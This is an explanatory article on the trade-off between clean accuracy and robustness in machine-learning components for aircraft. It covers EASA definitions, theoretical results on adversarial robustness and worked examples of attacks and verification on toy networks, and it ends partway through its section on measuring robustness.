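# The trade-off between performance and robustness in machine-learning models used in aircraft

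## What performance and robustness mean for a learned aircraft component

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by an engineer. Its *performance*, also called clean accuracy, is how often or how closely it gives the right answer on undisturbed inputs of the kind it was trained for. Its *robustness* is its ability to keep giving acceptable answers when those inputs are disturbed, such as by electrical noise in a sensor, fog in front of a camera, or deliberate manipulation by someone who wants the model to fail. An aircraft component needs both, but the methods that raise one often lower the other. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) cites several studies that observed this trade-off for deliberate manipulation and several proofs that it exists in simple cases, but adds that researchers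 still dispute whether it is unavoidable in general.

### From examples to a frozen function

Most of the models engineers propose for aircraft are neural networks. A neural network is a long formula that turns input numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or accelerations from sensors in the airframe, into output numbers. It works in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

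To train the network, engineers collect pairs of an input x and a label y, the correct answer for that input. The weights start at random values. A cost function measures the gap between the network's output and the label, and the training algorithm adjusts each weight in the direction that shrinks the gap, repeating this over the whole training set many times. The engineers use a second set of pairs, the validation data, to choose settings such as the number of layers. They keep a third set, the test data, out of training altogether and use it for the final measurement of performance.

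The engineers then freeze the network. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning, they turn the weights into constants, remove the parts that only training needs, and convert the rest into a form that the aircraft's computer can run. They may also change the arithmetic, for example to fixed-point numbers. They then have to check that the installed version still behaves like the trained one. EASA's guidance does not cover networks that keep learning in flight. The installed network is therefore a fixed function f, and engineers can ask exact questions about it.

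Engineers cannot determine a neural network's performance or robustness by reading its code. They trace each line of conventional aviation software to a requirement, but they cannot do the same for a network's individual weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) observes that, in practice, assurance for a neural network often consists only of a score on held-out data. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, treats testing as only one part of verification, because tests cannot show that errors are absent.

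### Three uses in aircraft

Engineers can compute from physics how a manoeuvre or gust loads a wing and what stress results at a given point, but a detailed simulation is far too slow to run for every moment of every flight. A *surrogate model* is a fast approximation trained on results of the slow calculation, and EASA lists structural dynamics among the things such models represent. In *Machine Learning Surrogates for Predicting Response of an Aero-Structural-Sloshing System* (2019), networks predicted the aerodynamic load on a moving aerofoil and the load from fuel sloshing in a tank that moved with it. The results agreed well with the full fluid simulation and required 96.21% less computation. The networks predicted loads rather than stresses, but they replaced a slow physics calculation in the same way. For aircraft design, *SmOOD* (2022) found that plain feedforward networks predicted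 three performance quantities better than Gaussian processes, the usual statistical tool for surrogates.

Camera-based tasks are different because no equation can find a runway from pixels. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes landing systems that first detect the runway in the image, then estimate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to it, and use that estimate to produce guidance. The network that detects the runway may output the image positions of a few key points, such as the runway's corners. Similar networks detect other aircraft. According to *LARD 2.0*, landing by vision alone is technically feasible, but published work seldom describes in detail the conditions its images cover.

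ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems that advise or command a manoeuvre when two aircraft come too close, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed good manoeuvres in advance for a grid of encounters and stored the results in lookup tables. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), the tables for horizontal avoidance alone take up several gigabytes, which strains typical onboard computers, and reading from them takes time. One remedy is to train an ensemble of small networks to reproduce the tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) traces the history of this approach. Unlike the camera engineer, the designer of these networks can look up the right answer at every grid point.

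Research on these uses is ahead of their adoption in service. In *Contributions à la Robustesse de l'Apprentissage Machine*, a doctoral thesis from the French civil aviation university, Shi-Garrier (2024) listed a dozen aviation applications, including ACAS Xu, and noted that only those without a safety-critical role were in use.

### Performance and the operational design domain

Suppose that inputs and their labels come from some distribution D, which describes how often each situation turns up. The *clean error* of a model f is the probability that it answers wrongly on a fresh input from D:

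R_clean(f) = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

Clean accuracy is one minus the error rate. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) defines it as the average of a quantity that is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so on a test set it is the fraction of predictions that are correct. A model that predicts stress never matches the true value exactly, so engineers either report the typical size of its error or set a tolerance and count every prediction outside it as wrong.

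Clean accuracy means little unless D is specified. Aviation specifies it through the *operational design domain*, the stated range of conditions in which the component has to work. EASA asks that the domain include the limits of each parameter, how values are distributed within those limits, and how the range of one parameter depends on another. For example, a runway camera might have to work at distances up to five kilometres in clear air but only up to one kilometre in haze. Clean accuracy on images from inside the domain doesn't measure performance on images from outside it, and if the test set has ninety noon images for every ten at dusk, it mostly reflects performance at noon.

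### Perturbations, stability and robust error

A *perturbation* is a change to an input, from x to a nearby x′. Its size is the distance between the two, written ‖x′ − x‖, which is commonly measured as either the largest change in any single input number or the straight-line distance. The maximum permitted size is ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01 by the first measure, every pixel may change at once, in any pattern, by up to a hundredth of the full range.

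*Stability* is the property that small input fluctuations change the output only within a set tolerance. With τ for that tolerance, the condition is:

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ τ

EASA's formula for stability uses δ for the input change and ε for the output change, whereas research papers normally use ε for the input change. A function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, gives one way to guarantee the stability condition. The condition compares the model's outputs only with each other and does not use the label y.

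*Robust error* brings the label back. It is the probability that at least one permitted perturbation leads to a wrong answer:

R_rob(f, ε) = P[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y ]

*Robust accuracy* is one minus robust error, which is the share of inputs on which the model is right for every perturbation up to size ε. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that robust error is never lower than clean error. Every input x lies within ε of itself, so if the model is wrong on x, then x′ = x is a permitted point with a wrong answer, and x counts towards robust error too. Robust error may also include inputs on which the model is right but gives a wrong answer at another point within ε. When ε is zero, x′ can only be x, and the two errors are equal. As ε grows, so does the set of permitted points, and robust error can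 only rise or stay level, so a robust accuracy figure means little without its ε.

The formula assumes that y stays the correct answer everywhere within ε of x. That is reasonable for a slightly brighter picture of the same runway. It is less reasonable for two aircraft whose geometry is right at the point where the table switches from "turn left" to "turn right", because a network that copied the table perfectly would count as wrong there. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* proposes comparing the model's output at x′ with the correct answer at x′ instead.

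The formula is also strict in that one bad x′ among millions of harmless ones is enough to fail the input. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* calls this deterministic robustness and contrasts it with probabilistic robustness, which tolerates a small share of bad points around x. The paper argues that probabilistic robustness is often enough in practice.

Both kinds are local because they start from a particular x. An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), distinguishes local properties from global ones, which hold over all possible inputs. A global property is easier to write down when each input number has a physical meaning, as in the standard's example of air-traffic collision avoidance. It is harder for images, because nobody can list the valid values of an individual pixel.

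### A model can be stable and wrong

Two hypothetical networks each answer "runway" or "no runway" for the same 100 hypothetical test images, some of which contain a runway. In this example, someone has checked every perturbation of each image up to ε. A network is accurate on an image if its answer for the unperturbed image is correct, and stable on that image if no perturbation up to ε changes its answer.

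| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and stable | 78 | 84 |
| Accurate but not stable | 14 | 2 |
| Wrong but stable | 6 | 13 |
| Wrong and not stable | 2 | 1 |
| Clean accuracy | 92% | 86% |
| Share of images that are stable | 84% | 97% |
| Robust accuracy | 78% | 84% |

Clean accuracy is the sum of the first two rows. Robust accuracy is the first row alone, because it counts only pictures for which the model's answer is right and stays the same under every perturbation. The difference between them is the second row, which is 14 points for A and 2 for B.

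B gives a stable answer on 97 images, but on 13 of those the answer is wrong. These 13 might show a runway at dusk, for example, with B answering "no runway" however the brightness is adjusted. A stability test would pass all 13. The extreme case is a network that ignores the picture and always answers "runway". Its answer never changes, but if half the pictures have no runway, it is wrong half the time. Zhang and colleagues use such a constant classifier in a toy problem, where its clean error and robust error are both one half.

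Network A has higher clean accuracy than network B but lower robust accuracy. Clean accuracy measures average performance over many flights, and an average would be enough to choose between film recommenders. An aircraft designer must also know the worst case, because certification has to establish that a system performs its function safely under all foreseeable conditions, and one wrong answer close to the ground can cause a crash.

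### Two vocabularies

EASA's concept paper distinguishes stability from robustness, two properties that research papers tend to conflate. Stability concerns ordinary fluctuation in the data, such as sensor noise, and the applicant has to verify it across the whole operational design domain. Robustness is the broader term, meaning a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions". For a learned component, EASA divides robustness into generalisation, which is good performance on unseen data similar to the training data, and robustness in adverse conditions. These include rare situations inside the domain, data unlike the training data, and adversarial cases. EASA sets separate verification objectives for stability and for robustness in adverse conditions.

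Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for several different properties. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) found that computer-vision papers had used the word for resistance to attack, tolerance of corrupted images, generalisation to new domains, and even accuracy on a held-out test set. They recommend first asking "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". Shi-Garrier notes that what aviation calls model stability usually appears in the research literature as robustness to adversarial attack.

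The match is imperfect because a research result on adversarial examples within a small ε falls under both of EASA's headings. The size of the perturbation belongs with stability, while the search for the worst one belongs with adverse conditions. The boundary between the headings also varies within aviation. Shi-Garrier, citing EASA's first guidance of 2021, places adverse conditions, including edge cases, outside the operational design domain. The 2024 text puts edge cases inside it and adds tests on out-of-distribution data.

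### Four kinds of disturbance

Small noise, such as flicker in a pixel, drift in a strain gauge or rounding in a reported altitude, is the mildest kind of input disturbance. It is always present, stays small and has no particular direction. A small bound ε on the size of the disturbance describes it fairly well.

ε describes natural changes such as fog, snow or a low sun badly. Fog alters nearly every pixel by far more than a hundredth of the range, but the runway has not moved, so the right answer is the same. High robust accuracy at a small ε is therefore weak evidence of how a model performs in fog. EASA gives snow and fog as examples of edge or corner cases within the operational design domain. An edge case has a rare value for one parameter of the domain, and a corner case has rare values for at least two at once, such as fog at an unusually steep approach angle.

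An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike the data on which the model was trained. It might be a picture of an airport whose markings appear in no training image, or a load from a manoeuvre that nobody simulated. Such an input can still be inside the operational design domain. If the domain allows fog but the training set contains none, a foggy picture is inside the domain and out of distribution. EASA uses the term *novelty* for an input that satisfies every stated limit but that the designers would have excluded had they thought of one more parameter. There may be no reason to expect a sensible answer for inputs like these, so the useful response is to detect them.

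*Adversarial examples* are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. EASA gives the example of an attacker who projects images onto a runway so that a landing assistant warns the pilot of an object there. The alteration can be as small as noise, but unlike noise, it comes from a search that picks out the one harmful pattern among a vast number of harmless ones.

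Tamponi and colleagues report that the literature usually uses only two categories of robustness, adversarial and natural, and puts both fog and out-of-distribution data in the second. These categories are too coarse for aircraft, because the designer of a camera-based landing system would want it to land in fog it was trained for but refrain from landing at an airport missing from its training data.

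The importance of adversarial robustness in flight is debatable. Shi-Garrier thinks it is misleading to treat it as a security problem, because a real attacker knows little about the model, has no direct access to it, and can do more damage more easily elsewhere in the system. He studies adversarial examples anyway, because noise, sensor faults and human error also cause small perturbations, and he regards vulnerability to attack as a measure of the model's worst-case accuracy. That seems right, but sensor faults aren't chosen to fool the model, and the chance that one produces the worst possible perturbation may be tiny. Robust accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the model's accuracy under small noise, and the actual accuracy will usually be higher.

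## Why a more accurate model can be less robust

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the more accurate networks tended to fail under smaller perturbations. One curve fitted to the results implies that the perturbation needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy on unaltered images is roughly half that needed at 70%. The networks also differed in design, so this comparison alone can't prove that higher accuracy made them less robust.

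Experiments that hold the design fixed support the same conclusion. *Adversarial training* replaces each training input with the most damaging perturbed version that a search can find within ε, then adjusts the weights to classify that version correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared networks trained with and without it on increasing amounts of data. With few images, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On the full training sets, it lowered clean accuracy, and more so at larger ε.

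Poor training can lower both accuracy and robustness, so such a drop isn't always a true trade-off. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) plots each possible setting of a network's weights by its average loss on clean inputs and its average loss under worst-case perturbations of size up to ε. Some settings form a frontier where reducing one loss means increasing the other, and a designer has to choose between the two only on that frontier. The paper measures the trade-off as the extra clean loss at the frontier's most robust end. For small ε, and under assumptions that include a smooth loss function with one clear minimum, this extra loss grows roughly as ε², so halving ε would cut it to about a quarter. This happens because the best weights move by an amount proportional to ε, and the clean loss rises roughly with the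 square of the distance from its minimum.

The frontier measures the size of the trade-off but does not explain it. At least four mechanisms can produce such a trade-off, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

### Useful features that are easy to disturb

A feature is any quantity in the input that helps to predict the label. Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task with one strong feature and d weak ones:

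y = +1 or −1, with equal probability

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy plus independent random noise with standard deviation 1

As a rough illustration, suppose +1 means "runway" and −1 means "no runway". The strong feature might be a pair of converging edges, which roads sometimes have too. The weak features might be thousands of faint statistics of individual pixels.

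When p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is nearly useless because its sign is right only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise, reducing its standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The average is then centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A training algorithm that rewards clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

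If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, each shift is tiny compared with the feature's own noise, but together they move the average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same shift moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, so its sign does not change and the simple model's accuracy stays at 95%.

A cleverer combination of the features cannot escape this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if any classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task, and ε is at least 2η, then

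robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ, so a model with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, one with 99% at most 19%, and one with 99.9% at most 1.9%.

Suppose a model errs on one of 100 inputs. On about 5 of them, the strong feature is wrong while the weak ones together are right, so the model must follow the weak features on at least 4 of those 5. The attacker then shifts the weak features of the 95 ordinary inputs. Each now looks exactly like an unperturbed input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so the model follows the weak features at least four times in five and is right on at most 19 of the 95. After the attack, every feature of the remaining 5 inputs points to the wrong class.

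The bound holds no matter how much data the engineers collect, because it comes from the task itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, still gives the same explanation: a robust model can use a feature only if that feature remains predictive after the permitted perturbation.

How much this matters in an aircraft depends on the disturbance. Independent random errors of 0.06 on each weak feature would move the average by only about 0.0006, which is harmless. But if a shared calibration error made every weak feature read 0.06 too low, the model would output "no runway" for nearly every picture of a runway, even without an attack. This is partly an artefact of a task in which all the weak features point the same way. In real images their signs would be mixed, so a uniform offset would partly cancel.

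The shift needed to mislead the model shrinks as the number of features, d, grows. For the average to reach 99.9% accuracy, η has to be about 3/√d, so the damaging shift is about 6/√d. With 10,000 features, that is 0.06. With nine, it is 2, which is hardly a small perturbation and is large enough to reverse the strong feature as well. This mechanism is therefore a greater concern for a runway camera than for a stress predictor that reads a few sensors.

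A second family of tasks gives the same conflict in a less extreme form. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied tasks in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, and proved that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy there even with unlimited data. His formula for the best classifier shows how. When the features vary independently, the weights that maximise clean accuracy and robust accuracy are

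clean: weight = mean / variance

robust: weight = mean / (variance + τ)

where τ rises with ε. Robustness amounts to treating every feature as noisier than it is. The penalty falls hardest on faint, steady features, whose variance is small compared with τ.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The model that maximizes clean accuracy gives the second feature 40 times the weight of the first and reaches 98.7%. But a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.133 is larger than the second feature's mean, and the model's robust accuracy is 44%. The model that maximizes robust accuracy at that perturbation size weights the two features about equally. Its clean accuracy is 86.6% and its robust accuracy is 81.9%.

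### Too few examples

Sometimes a model exists that is both accurate and robust, but there is too little training data to find it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed two classes centred on opposite points, θ and −θ, with random noise added to each of d coordinates. They chose the noise level so that a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Reaching the same robust accuracy takes a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, and they proved that no learning algorithm can do it with far fewer. At a fixed ε, having a hundred times as many coordinates means that about ten times as many examples are needed.

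To see where the extra demand comes from, let d be 10,000, let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner multiplies its one training example by its label and uses the result as its weights, which are mostly noise. The noise in a fresh input is unrelated to the noise in the weights, so their effects largely cancel over the 10,000 coordinates, and clean accuracy exceeds 99.9%. But an attacker who knows the weights can shift each coordinate by 0.25 in the direction that hurts accuracy. The effects of the noise in the weights then add up instead of cancelling, and robust accuracy drops to about one half. Averaging five training examples removes enough noise to raise robust accuracy above 99.9% too, but clean accuracy with one example doesn't show that the other four are needed.

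Robustness does not always require extra data. For inputs made only of +1s and −1s, Schmidt and colleagues found that a model needs no extra data if it first rounds every number to the nearer of the two, because rounding erases small perturbations. They suggest that this is why robustness had proved easy to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their adversarially trained network fitted the training images even under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on new ones. Runway images in haze seem closer to CIFAR-10 because they contain many intermediate greys.

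Schmidt and colleagues explain why an accurate model may lack robustness, but not why making a model more robust should reduce its accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, using a three-input example in which adding correct training data makes the model less accurate.

Their example can be recast as a hypothetical model that predicts stress. The true stress rises by 1 unit per unit of input u, by 2 units per unit of input w, and not at all with input v. In service, the average square of v is 10 and that of u is 1, so v varies far more than u. The engineers start with one training point, where w is 1 and the other inputs are 0. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit this point, which are 0 for u, 0 for v and 2 for w. The resulting model omits the effect of u, and its mean squared error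 is 1.

The engineers then add a second correct point, with u = 1, v = 1 and a stress of 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are 0.5 for u and 0.5 for v. The error from u falls to a quarter of its previous value. But the model's prediction now also depends on v, which has no effect on stress and varies widely in flight, so the mean squared error rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. A third correct point with different values of u and v would cut the error to zero.

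Adversarial training adds points in much the same way. It constrains the model's behaviour in the directions of the perturbations, and the learner's bias toward small weights can then cause errors in other directions. These errors reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs if those inputs vary a lot in those directions. Raghunathan and colleagues show that this loss of accuracy can't occur in their linear setting when the data span every direction. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew.

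Tsipras and colleagues had found that the gap opened as the amount of data increased. The two observations may come from different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite Min and colleagues, who proved for simple models that the gap first widens and then closes with more data when perturbations are small. The gap never closes if perturbations are large enough to change the right answer.

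### A limit on how fast the output may change

Numerical outputs such as stress have a limit of their own. Let h be the true quantity and f a model with Lipschitz constant L, so that its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Take inputs a and b a distance D apart, and let the true output differ by G between them. To get from h(a) to h(b), one can go from h(a) to f(a), from there to f(b), and from there to h(b). The direct gap can't exceed the sum of the three steps:

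G ≤ |h(a) − f(a)| + LD + |f(b) − h(b)|

The outer terms on the right are the model's errors at a and b. Together they come to at least G − LD, so at one of the two points the model errs by at least

(G − LD) / 2

The bound applies to every model with that Lipschitz constant, whatever its architecture or training data. It constrains the model only when G is larger than LD, that is, when the true quantity changes faster than the model's output can.

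A stability requirement can impose this limit even if it doesn't mention L. Suppose the stress at a point on a wing rises by 80 megapascals (MPa) for each additional g of load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. The accelerometer that measures load factor has noise of up to 0.05 g, and an engineer requires that a change of that size move the predicted stress by at most 2 MPa. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general. From 1.0 g to 1.5 g there are ten steps of 0.05 g, so the prediction can rise by at most 20 MPa while the true stress rises by 40 MPa. The model must therefore be wrong by at least 10 MPa somewhere in that range. From 1.0 g to 2.5 g, the prediction can rise by at most 60 MPa while the true stress rises by 120 MPa, so the error must reach at least 30 MPa. The model would pass its stability test but be least accurate in hard manoeuvres, where stress matters most.

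The requirement is at fault, because a change of 0.05 g alters the true stress by 4 MPa, and a tolerance of 2 MPa would require the model's output to vary less than the stress itself. With a tolerance of 4 MPa, the bound falls to zero. The engineer may still dislike the output changing by 4 MPa when only the reading has changed, but a model given a single reading can't distinguish sensor noise from a real change in load.

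If the true output jumps, no value of L is large enough for the model to match it everywhere. Two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together, so a continuous model must be wrong by about half the size of the jump near one of them. The advisories in a collision-avoidance table jump in this way.

### Robustness to changes that matter

A similar problem arises for a classifier when ε is large enough to include inputs with a different correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error. A model makes a *sensitivity* error when its answer changes although the correct answer hasn't, and an *invariance* error when the correct answer changes but the model's answer doesn't. Robust accuracy is measured against the original label, so it counts only sensitivity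 errors, and a model can score higher by becoming insensitive to changes that should alter its answer.

Distance in pixels is a poor measure of what a change means, which makes it hard to choose an ε that excludes real changes but still covers faint noise. Consider a hypothetical sky image of one million grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. An approaching aircraft covers 100 pixels and is darker than the sky by 0.4. Painting it out is a perturbation of straight-line size √(100 × 0.4²) = 4. Changing every pixel by 0.004, about one brightness step in an 8-bit image, is also a perturbation of size 4, but nobody would see it. If the designer demands robustness to every perturbation of that size around the empty sky, the model must output "no aircraft" even with the aircraft in plain view. With a smaller ε, faint noise may cause the model to make errors. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this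 difficulty arises in any image set with small objects.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the effect on MNIST, where researchers had achieved robustness at unusually large ε. An algorithm altered 100 digits, within ε, to look like other digits, and a member of the team altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, 21% of the algorithm's alterations and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

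They then tested a network for which other researchers had proved at least 87% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images that the algorithm had altered at this ε, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answers matched the labels people chose for the altered images only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same across a region in which the correct answer changes.

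Undefended networks did better at this task. On the successful alterations at ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the human labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that ε never did. Across a range of networks, training against larger perturbations made these errors more frequent.

Clean test scores may not reveal any of this. MNIST contains tidy, centred digits and very few images in between, so a model can learn to ignore differences that never appear in its test images. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. In MNIST it is a fairly good sign of an 8, even under perturbations of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. A model could learn a similar shortcut from a runway data set with no obstructed runways.

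Keeping the same answer under perturbation can lower a model's accuracy even when the correct answer doesn't change. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows with simple cases that if a two-way classifier is right less than half the time, making it more robust lowers its accuracy under perturbation. This happens because a perturbation that flips a wrong answer makes it right, and a more robust classifier flips fewer answers.

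### Is the conflict unavoidable?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off isn't inherent in ordinary image tasks. They measured how far apart images of different classes lie in four data sets, defining distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. If two images are more than 2ε apart and a perturbation changes each pixel by at most ε, no perturbed version of one can be identical to a perturbed version of the other, so a single model can classify both correctly.

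| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

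Every distance exceeds 2ε, after the removal of a few duplicated or very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues then proved that whenever classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is right on every input and stays right under perturbations up to r. For two classes they write it down directly. Its score for an input x is

(distance from x to the nearest "no runway" image − distance from x to the nearest "runway" image) / 2r

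with runways standing in for their classes. On a true runway image the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r and the score by less than 1. The score therefore stays positive, and the answer stays "runway". The score's Lipschitz constant is 1/r, which is just enough for it to climb from −1 to +1 across a gap of 2r. In this case the slope bound forces no error at all.

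Training may not find such a classifier, however. The formula uses the distance to the nearest of *all possible* runway images, and the engineers have only a sample. If they use the nearest training image instead, the guarantee no longer holds. Separation keeps images of the wrong class at least a certain distance away, but the nearest training image of the right class may be even further away. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier example, by other researchers, in which computing a classifier that is both robust and accurate is far harder than computing one that is only accurate.

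In Yang and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network reached 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on test images. An adversarially trained network reached 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on its training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. The architecture could evidently represent a function that was accurate and robust around the training images, but what the network learned didn't carry over to new ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off and that it is not inherent. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the ten most robust models in each category still had clean accuracy 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points below that of the median ordinary model. Such a gap would be expected whether the conflict was inherent or training methods were still inadequate, so it doesn't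 settle the question.

The two sides' proofs are compatible. The classes in the task of Tsipras and colleagues overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the noise in the weak features is unbounded, so the separation theorem doesn't apply. The two sides disagree about which case real data resemble. Tsipras and colleagues add that even where a perfect classifier exists, trained models may still get their high scores from fragile features, and will lose accuracy when robust training removes those features.

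The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they seem. On MNIST, no two training images of different classes are closer than 0.737, yet Tramèr and colleagues changed what people saw in some digits with alterations of 0.3. The altered images were recognisable digits that were not in the data set. Separation between classes in a clean data set is therefore little evidence that the inputs a component could meet are also well separated. In aviation, some classes have no gap between them. As fog thickens, "runway visible" gradually becomes "runway not visible", and near the change-over a small perturbation can alter the correct answer.

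For classes that overlap in this way, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier (the ideal boundary) with that of the most robust one. If the model can take any shape, the two boundaries lie within a distance proportional to ε of each other when the ideal boundary is smooth, and proportional to √ε when it has corners. Both classes are almost equally likely close to the ideal boundary, so moving a smooth boundary by a distance proportional to ε should raise the clean error by only about ε². Deng and colleagues derived the same quadratic relationship by a different method. Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Nakkiran, who found a task on which no linear classifier can have both low clean error and low robust error, and attributed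 this to the simplicity of the models.

This guarantee has two limitations. First, the constant in front of ε grows with the number of inputs, so for an image with thousands of pixels the guarantee may be too loose to be useful. Second, with finite data, the proof needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs d, typically on the order of ε^(−2d). For ε = 0.1, that is ten billion examples for five inputs and 10^20,000 for 10,000 inputs. These numbers are sufficient, and fewer examples may be enough in practice, but a rough argument by Morris and colleagues suggests that the minimum also grows exponentially. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for components with a few inputs and a readily available source of correct answers, such as a lookup table, than for those that process camera images.

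An engineer can gather some evidence about a particular component by repeating, with the component's own data, a comparison that Raghunathan and colleagues made on CIFAR-10. The engineer trains the model with and without perturbed inputs on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it. If the gap in clean accuracy between the two versions narrows with each step, data from more flights or simulations may close it. If the gap stays level, more of the same data probably won't help. The engineer then has to ask whether the perturbations within ε include changes that should alter the answer, and how much of the clean accuracy depends on features that the permitted perturbations can erase.

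## How robustness is measured and proved

That experiment shows how much robust training reduces clean accuracy. The engineer also has to measure how much robustness it adds, which is hard because the definition of robust accuracy covers every perturbation up to size ε. A model with 216 inputs has 2²¹⁶, or about 10⁶⁵, combinations of just the highest and lowest permitted value of each input. Airbus used to sample random points around each test input. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as partial and computationally demanding.

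Engineers now have three better options. They can search deliberately for a perturbation that makes the model fail, calculate limits that its output can't exceed, or solve for the worst case exactly. A network small enough to work through by hand shows what each check can conclude:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

z₁ = max(0, h₁) and z₂ = max(0, h₂)

y = z₁ − z₂

At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and the output y is 2. Suppose each input may be off by up to 1, so that x₁ lies between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 2, and the engineer requires y to stay within τ of 2. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, reduces requirements of this kind to a single number g, the distance by which an output lies beyond its limits. Here

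g = |y − 2| − τ

and the requirement holds if g is at most zero for every permitted input. A search finds a value that g really takes, so the maximum of g is at least that large. Layer-by-layer bounds give a value that g can't exceed. Exact solving gives the maximum itself.

### Searching for a failing input

An attack uses gradients to adjust the input while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses them to adjust the weights. Near (2, 1) both neurons are active and y equals 2x₂, so changing x₁ has no effect and lowering x₂ lowers y twice as fast. A single step to the edge of the permitted range gives the input (2, 0), where y is 0. If τ is 1.5, y may not fall below 0.5, so this is a violation, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that input. Projected gradient descent, the usual stronger attack, takes many small steps and returns to the nearest permitted point whenever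 a step leaves the region.

If τ is 2.2, y may fall as low as −0.2. The attack again reaches 0 and finds no violation, but that doesn't prove there is none. In a larger network, the gradient can lead to a point that is worse than all those near it but not the worst overall. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper limit on the true value.

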